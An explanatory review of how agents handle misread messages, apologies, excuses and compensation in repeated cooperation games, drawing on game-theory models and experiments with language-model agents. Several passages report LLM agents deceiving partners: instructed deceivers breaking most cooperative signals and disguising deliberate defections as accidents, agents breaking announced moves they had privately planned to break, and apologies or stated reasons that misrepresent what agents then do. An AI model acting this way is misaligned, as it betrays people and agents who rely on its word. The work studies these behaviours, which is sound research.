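Au and Nau entered nine versions of their program in a 2005 tournament of 165 programs, in which 10 percent of moves were reversed at random. Seven finished in the top ten, and the best came third. The two programs above it each had help from 19 others by the same entrant, which sacrificed their own scores to raise its score. Tit for tat came 33rd. Against programs outside such teams, the best version reached mutual cooperation in 54 percent of rounds, compared with 33 percent for tit for tat. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, reached 55 percent but finished 30th, partly because it kept cooperating with defecting partners more often than the best version did.

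Au and Nau point out that a "hypocrite" can exploit the method by playing tit for tat most of the time and occasionally defecting on purpose, which looks just like noise. If there were no real errors, a hypocrite that defects in every tenth round would average 3.2 points a round, and its tolerant partner would average 2.7.

The tournament included only implementation errors, so both players always saw the same moves. The method should also cope with an isolated perception error, because its tolerance doesn't depend on what caused the odd move, but the tournament didn't test this.

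Applying the method to sentences would be harder. A program that remembers one round of the prisoner's dilemma has only four situations to learn about, and each recurs often. Sentences rarely recur word for word, so an agent would first have to sort them into types such as offers, refusals and complaints, and it can misread them as it does so. If it reads "hold back" as announcing a cut every time, it will learn as a firm rule that its partner announces cuts, and it will never see a violation that could alert it to the mistake. Language-model agents may also behave less regularly than the tournament's programs, many of which followed fixed rules.

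The method looks more promising if the agent can see what its partner does after each message. It could then learn rules that link words to actions, such as "after 'hold back', the partner contributes 10 hours and draws 6". The agent would correct its misreading within a few rounds, without discussion. It would also have reason to wait before retaliating against a single hostile-looking message from a partner that has always contributed in full. A language model could do the sorting, but there seems to be no published test of this.

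### Joining meaning and repetition

None of these models covers everything that matters for misread messages between agents that can retaliate:

| Model | Repeated exchanges | Effect of trust on reading | Range of meanings | Choice of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blume and Board | no | through known interests | fixed list | from the sender's own messages |
| Hagenbach and Koessler | no | through known interests | fixed list | any message, understood or not |
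| Blume | no | through known interests | fixed list | begins with conventional meanings |
| Noisy channel | no | can reverse it | fixed list | yes, in Wu and Cai's version |
| Rational speech acts | no | can reverse it | fixed list | central to the model |
| Hawkins and colleagues | yes | none, since partners always cooperate | fixed list, but words can change meaning | yes |
| Au and Nau | yes | no messages to read | no messages | no messages |

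The model by Hawkins and colleagues comes closest to joining the two lines of work, since it has both meanings and repetition. It lacks a partner that might be hostile, and a reader that might retaliate. There seems to be no published model that adds these, but it isn't hard to sketch one. The reader would keep track of two hidden facts about its partner, its attitude z and its vocabulary φ, and revise both together:

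P(z, φ | words, move) ∝ P(move | z) × P(words | move, φ) × P(z) × P(φ)

Suppose that a friendly partner pays in full and draws less in 90 percent of rounds, while a hostile one does so in 10 percent and otherwise pays less. Whichever it is, it says "I'll hold back this round" half the time when the phrase fits its plan in its own vocabulary, and 5 percent of the time when it doesn't. The reader begins with an open mind about its partner's attitude but is 80 percent sure that the phrase means paying less:

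| | Partner is friendly | The phrase means drawing less |
|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 50% | 20% |
| After "I'll hold back this round" | 30% | 20% |
| After seeing the partner pay in full and draw less | 90% | 71% |

The message alone lowers the reader's trust in its partner, and the reader now sees only a 25 percent chance that the partner will pay in full. Retaliating now would punish a partner that is about to help it. If the reader waits for the payment, it revises its view of both the partner and the phrase, and the next time it reads "I'll hold back this round", it will see a 90 percent chance of full payment.

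If the reader can't see payments, its estimate of what the phrase means never changes, and each repetition lowers its trust a little further, toward 20 percent.

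## Clarification, apology and false excuses

The reader could stop this decline by asking, "How many hours will you contribute?" If its partner answers "Ten", the reader learns what "hold back" means before it cuts its own hours. So agents can use messages to correct misunderstandings caused by earlier ones. But a partner that plans to contribute less can also answer "Ten", or claim afterwards that the reader misunderstood it.

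### What each kind of repair can fix

Different kinds of repair act on different steps between a misreading and retaliation:

| Repair | Example from the pool | Step it acts on | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | "Will you draw less or pay less?" | reading | the reader suspects that it may be wrong |
| Restating | "So you'll pay in only 6 hours?" | reading | the writer notices the mistake |
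| Explaining | "I paid 6 because I thought you would too" | the partner's view of the cut | the partner believes it |
| Apologising | "Sorry, I should have checked. I'll pay 10 next time" | the partner's view and its answer | the agent knows that it was at fault |
| Compensating | paying 14 hours in the next round | the partner's answer | the payment is large enough, and the partner can see it |

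A habit of restating offers is safer than asking only when in doubt, because it also catches mistakes that the reader doesn't suspect.

The writer can explain too. If it says, "I meant that I'd draw less, so that you could finish your job," it corrects both the reading and the reader's idea of its motive. Apologies are harder to use after a misreading because each side thinks the other defected first, which is also why contrition fails. Somebody usually has to ask or explain before either side knows it has anything to apologise for.

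### People who could explain themselves

In *How to cope with "noise" in social dilemmas*, Tazelaar, Van Lange and Ouwerkerk (2004) studied accidents that made people seem less cooperative than they meant to be. In their first experiment, the accidents worsened people's impressions of their partner's intentions and reduced cooperation. Communication about the accidents reduced both effects. In a second experiment, the same pattern appeared only among people with low trust.

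That is roughly what the attribution formula predicts. A very trusting reader already attributes an apparent defection to error, so an explanation adds little, but it could change a less trusting reader's mind. A further analysis by Tazelaar and colleagues suggests that communication worked partly by improving people's impressions of their partner's intentions, which is the attribution step in the chain.

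Explanations are less useful when people can lie. In *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (2016), Arechar, Dreber and colleagues had 312 people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 7/8 chance of another round and a 1/8 chance that the computer would reverse a move. In half of the sessions, players sent a message with every move, saying which action they had chosen. The message always arrived intact but didn't have to be true. When a defection came with the message "I chose A", where A meant cooperating, the message was in effect the excuse "I meant to cooperate".

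| Benefit of cooperation | Messages | Cooperation in first rounds | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the cost | no | 39% | 25% |
| 1.5 times the cost | yes | 28% | 21% |
| 2 times the cost | no | 47% | 33% |
| 2 times the cost | yes | 60% | 44% |

Messages increased cooperation when the benefit was twice the cost. With the lower benefit they did not help and may have reduced it, although the declines could be due to chance. Arechar and colleagues attribute the difference to the incentives. The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation with the higher benefit even if players don't see each other's intentions, but it can't with the lower benefit, at least with simple strategies, so a selfish player then has little reason to mean what it says.

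In the experiment by Rand and colleagues, which used the same error rate, showing people their partner's real intentions nearly doubled cooperation at this lower benefit. Claims about intentions had no similar effect, so the increase evidently depended on the information being reliable.

Most excuses were false, although most people were fairly honest. Their messages matched their intended moves 78 percent of the time with the higher benefit and 68 percent with the lower. But only 24 percent of the defections that came with a cooperative message were real accidents with the higher benefit, and 8 percent with the lower, because accidents were rare. In 100 moves at the lower benefit, people sincerely cooperated about 20 times, and chance turned two or three of those moves into defections. They also tried to defect about 32 times while claiming to cooperate, and about 28 of those defections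 happened as intended. So about 30 defections came with an excuse, and only two or three of the excuses were true.

### Messages between language-model agents

The closest equivalent with language models is the experiment by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, in which Gemma 3 12B agents played 30-round games with 10 percent of moves reversed at random. In half of the games, each agent wrote one sentence after choosing its move, and its partner read the sentence before the next round.

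Among neutral agents, whose only instruction was to maximise their own payoff, messages raised the probability of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 0.09 to 0.22. In one game, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, and one wrote, "I hope we can both cooperate moving forward." Both cooperated in round 18 and in most rounds after that. The message proposes a fresh start without assigning fault, so two agents can accept it even if each blames the other.

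But the errors in this experiment came from software that reversed an agent's action, and both agents then saw the same wrong move. Neither had to discover that it had misread a message, so the rise from 0.09 to 0.22 shows that messages help agents recover from defections, not that they correct misreadings. It was also hard for the agents to explain the reversals, because the history they saw listed every executed move, including the reversed ones, as one the agent "chose". An agent may therefore not have known that it had meant to cooperate.

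Messages may also help simply by making play steadier, as in the experiment by Lorè and colleagues. Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, found a similar effect in most combinations of model and setting, even though they told the models to read messages with caution. Some of the recovery in Gemma's games might come from steadier play rather than repaired trust.

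Agents that Tirapongprasert and colleagues had told to deceive broke 84 percent of their cooperative signals, compared with 1.1 percent for neutral agents. The 84 percent includes cases where they passed off deliberate defections as accidents. A neutral agent's message reduced uncertainty about its next move by about half a bit, while a deceptive agent's message reduced it by almost nothing. A full bit would settle a choice between two equally likely moves.

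Deception did not benefit the liar in the long run in the prisoner's dilemma, because a partner could stop cooperating with it. It helped the liar a great deal in a game where four agents shared an orchard and could either harvest apples or clean up pollution. One deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 apples a round with messages and 3.76 without. The other three earned 1.38 each with messages and 2.14 without. The deceiver claimed to be cleaning in 43 percent of the rounds when it harvested. The others cleaned more often when they could talk, and they couldn't withhold the benefits of a clean orchard from the deceiver. The computing pool has the same weakness if an agent can draw hours without having contributed any.

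### Which models apologise, and what they do next

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested apologies in four commercial models. The researchers told two copies of the same model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, wrote up to 30 words if it did, and gave a reason. Both then saw each other's messages and chose their next move, which ended the trial. The researchers ran 8,160 trials, and in most of them the agents also saw one earlier round.

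GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected, and rarely otherwise. Mistral Large 3 also apologised nearly every time its partner had exploited it. Claude Opus 4.8 was less predictable. After exploiting its partner, it apologised about 70 percent of the time if both agents had apologised in the round before, but only 23 percent of the time if it alone had apologised. With one set of payoffs, it sometimes apologised even after both agents had cooperated.

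The next table shows how often the agents cooperated after one of them had apologised:

| Model | Apologiser, after exploiting its partner | Partner it had exploited | Apologiser, after mutual defection | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

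An apology from a GPT-5.5 or Gemini agent was a good sign that it would cooperate. But more than half of the Gemini agents that had just been exploited defected, even though the other agent had apologised and was almost certain to cooperate. After mutual defection, both sides usually apologised and then nearly always cooperated.

Mistral's apologies were a poor guide to whether it would cooperate next. After mutual defection, it cooperated 94 percent of the time when it had not apologised and 49 percent when it had. When it apologised after being exploited, it then defected in about four cases out of five. The agents' stated reasons for apologising were also a poor guide. After exploiting a partner, both Claude and Mistral often said that they were apologising to repair trust, but mutual cooperation followed in about 74 percent of those cases for Claude and 23 percent for Mistral.

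These results can't show that apologies cause cooperation, because the agents decided for themselves when to apologise. An agent that has already decided to cooperate may be more likely to apologise. The agents also hadn't misread anything. The prompt specified what they had chosen, so they were apologising for moves they had supposedly made on purpose.

### Repair during bargaining

The bargaining games of Yao and colleagues come closer to real misreadings because the agents held mistaken beliefs about each other's projects. In one round, an agent proposed a split based on the wrong requirements for its partner's project. The partner replied, "I think there might be some confusion about project requirements," gave the right quantities and suggested a different split. The first agent accepted, and the pair reached the best possible joint result.

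A language model labelled 23.8 percent of rounds as containing a repair, in which an agent noticed a problem and the two agents improved their shared understanding. The real figure is probably lower, because in a sample of 40 rounds the model found repairs in 40 percent while people found them in 15 percent. The model's agreement with people was 0.30, lower than for any other label.

The label appeared in 0.9 percent of the rounds in which the agents overdrew the pool, compared with 29.5 percent of rounds with the best possible result. The label applies only if the correction visibly succeeds, so it leaves out failed repairs. The difference therefore doesn't by itself show that repair prevents overdrawing.

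Agents often avoided a problem instead of discussing it. In 32.6 percent of rounds, at least one agent settled for a worse plan than seemed available, to avoid a possible conflict. This happened in 66.4 percent of the rounds in which agents did not overdraw but fell short of the best result.

Visible failures prompted changes much more reliably than missed earnings did. Pairs with unchanged projects repeated the same purchases only 0.6 percent of the time after overdrawing, but 29.2 percent of the time after earning less than they could have. An agent that misreads an offer but still gets a tolerable result may therefore never try to correct the misunderstanding.

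### The cost of believing an excuse

Suppose the reader sees that its partner has put only 6 hours into the pool, and the partner says, "You misunderstood me. I told you I'd put in less this round." Always accepting such excuses invites the partner to contribute too little again, but a reader that never accepts them can't correct its own mistakes. If it keeps misreading the same phrase, forgiveness alone won't end the conflict.

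How often an excuse must be true to be worth accepting depends on the stakes. Let t be the share of excuses that are true, G what the reader gains by accepting a true one, and L what it loses by accepting a false one. Accepting pays on average if:

t > L / (G + L)

The data from Arechar and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the threshold for people. With the higher benefit, some players always opened a game by cooperating and saying so. When their partner opened with a defection and a cooperative message, 70 percent of these players cooperated in the next round, compared with 49 percent of the others. They earned 0.30 points a round more than most other players if the defection had been an accident, and 0.18 less if it had been deliberate. Trusting the excuse therefore pays off when more than 0.18/0.48, or 37.5 percent, of such defections are accidents. In their games, 20 of 53 were (37.7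 percent), so trust about broke even. The estimate is rough because the trusting players may have differed in other ways too.

At the lower benefit, people who always defected while claiming to cooperate averaged 0.39 points a round, more than users of any other strategy. People who always defected and admitted it averaged 0.25.

The share of true excuses, t, can also change. It falls when readers accept excuses more often, because a dishonest partner then gains more by inventing them.

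When a partner claims that its message was misread, the reader can check the claim by rereading the message, which it can't do when the partner claims an accident. If the partner says it had announced a smaller payment, "I'll hold back this round" is consistent with that claim, but "I'll pay in 10 hours" isn't. This test catches only clumsy lies, since a partner that wants an excuse can choose a vague phrase in advance, but it limits false excuses to messages that really were ambiguous.

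### Track records

One way to judge an excuse is by the partner's past behaviour, as the players studied by Arechar and colleagues did. With the higher benefit, they forgave a defection with a cooperative message 52 percent of the time if the partner had cooperated and said so in the round before, but only 16 percent of the time if the partner had also defected with a cooperative message in that round. With the lower benefit, the figures were 31 and 7 percent. The excuse itself also mattered. When a partner that had cooperated in the round before now admitted choosing to defect, players forgave 32 percent of the time with the higher benefit and 14 percent with the lower.

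Track records are less informative for language models, because the same model can be honest in one task and dishonest in another. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six different games for ten rounds each. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in one game and 62 percent in another, while Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10 to 99 percent. In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had written more than 90 percent of the breaches into their private plans, so an agent that blamed a misunderstanding would usually have been lying. But in a game where one player had to volunteer for the group, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5 percent of its breaches.

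A record of kept promises also measures honesty, which is not the same as friendliness. In one of the games, five diners split a bill equally, and each gains by ordering an expensive meal at the others' expense. When Shi and colleagues mixed Claude and GPT-5.2 agents, nearly all of them at first announced a cheap meal but ordered an expensive one. By the fourth round they announced expensive meals, and their average trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, even though they ordered expensive meals throughout. Groups of Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones. They went against 98 percent of their announcements and earned 2.99 points each, compared with 2.00 in the groups that always ordered expensive meals.

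A record helps an agent only if the agent acts on it. When four Claude agents announced cheap meals, the single Llama agent playing with them tended to order a cheap one, but the Claude agents ordered expensive meals anyway. The Llama agent averaged 0.02 points a round, compared with 2.62 for the Claude agents. Every agent rated the others after each round and saw its ratings before planning the next, but the gap lasted all ten rounds.

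Misreadings can also make an honest partner look dishonest. If a reader misunderstands the same phrase five times, an honest partner will have to say "you misunderstood me" five times, and after two or three the reader may well conclude that the partner is lying. The reader could guard against this by noting which phrase each excuse concerned. Repeated excuses about one phrase suggest a difference in vocabulary, while excuses about many clear messages suggest dishonesty. An honest partner can help by dropping the phrase after the first misunderstanding.

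### Paying for a mistake

Apologies are harder to abuse when the apologiser has to pay. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) models simple players that agree to cooperate over many rounds but sometimes defect by mistake. A player that defects can keep the agreement going by apologising and paying its partner an amount γ. A cheat that defects and apologises in every round saves the cost of cooperating, c, but pays γ, so it does better than an honest player whenever γ is less than c. In the simulations, such cheats took over when γ was too low. When γ was higher than c, players that cooperated, apologised for their mistakes and forgave others did best, unless γ was so high that retaliating without apologising became more successful.

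By the same logic, an agent that has contributed 4 hours too few to the pool should give back more than 4. Its partner can check that this compensation arrived only if contributions are visible. In that case the shortfall is also on record, so the agent can compensate for it without settling whose fault the misunderstanding was.

In a second experiment with 480 trials, Ufeoshi and colleagues let agents take over some of their partner's penalty when they apologised. After an agent had exploited its partner, the results were:

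| Model | Offered compensation | Average amount, out of 10 points lost | Both then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 3% |

All eight of Gemini's partners that received compensation cooperated, whereas those that received only an apology often defected. This is encouraging, but eight cases are few, and Gemini chose when to pay. Claude's results suggest that compensation matters less, since both agents cooperated in 56 percent of the trials in which it apologised without paying. Mistral always paid, but only one of its 30 partners cooperated in return.

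The amounts don't explain these differences. In two of the three sets of payoffs, exploiting a cooperative partner earned an agent 2 points more than mutual cooperation, so the average payments more than cancelled the gain. In the third, the gain was 5 points, and the average payments at best matched it. The trials also ended after the next move, so agents had no future partnership to protect. Compensation may work better between agents that expect to meet again.

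### When the repair message goes wrong

Agents can garble or misread repair messages, just as they can any other message. In one trial described by Ufeoshi and colleagues, a Claude agent apologised and wrote, "Let's both cooperate with OptionA going forward", although Option A was defection. The other agent also suggested that both play Option A and "settle into cooperation", and both then defected.

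In another trial, one Claude agent proposed that both choose Option B, which was cooperation, while its partner proposed that both choose Option A. Each then did what the other had suggested, the first choosing A and the second B, so they failed to coordinate again. This looks like the problem in the model by Hawkins and colleagues, in which two partners who each adopt the other's meaning misunderstand each other a second time. The researchers chose these trials as illustrations, so they don't show how common such failures are.

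Restating an offer reduces the risk of misreading, but only if the new words can reveal the mistake. Suppose that agents independently misread 5 percent of messages but never misread a plain "yes". The reader restates every offer in its own words, and the writer confirms or corrects it. If the reader has misread the offer, the mistake remains when the writer misreads the restatement or the reader misreads the correction, which happens in about 10 percent of cases. About 0.5 percent of offers (0.05 × 0.0975) therefore stay misread. Another 0.2 percent become misread because the writer wrongly objects to a correct restatement and the reader misreads the objection. Restating thus cuts the error rate from 5 percent to about 0.7 percent. If the reader only asks, "So you'll hold back?", which doesn't reveal the mistake, the writer will say yes and the error rate will stay at 5 percent.

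Numbers work better than paraphrases in the pool, because a message like "I'll pay 10 and draw 6" is hard to misread. A small test by Yao and colleagues also suggests that agents do better when they state facts than when they guess at them. In 20 games with strongly conflicting goals, they told pairs of Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet agents to disclose what their projects needed. Overdrawing fell from 28.7 to 17.5 percent of rounds, and the share of rounds with the best joint result rose from 20.7 to 28.8 percent. When they instead asked each agent to think about its partner's likely strategy before buying, that share fell to 16.3 percent.

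Precise wording also makes later excuses easier to judge. The reader can accept "you misunderstood me" once for an ambiguous phrase, and ask for exact hours after that. If the partner then promises 10 hours and gives 6, it can no longer plausibly blame the reader's interpretation. The partner may still have forgotten its promise, as some of the bargaining agents did even after naming exact quantities themselves, or a fault may have changed the amount it gave.
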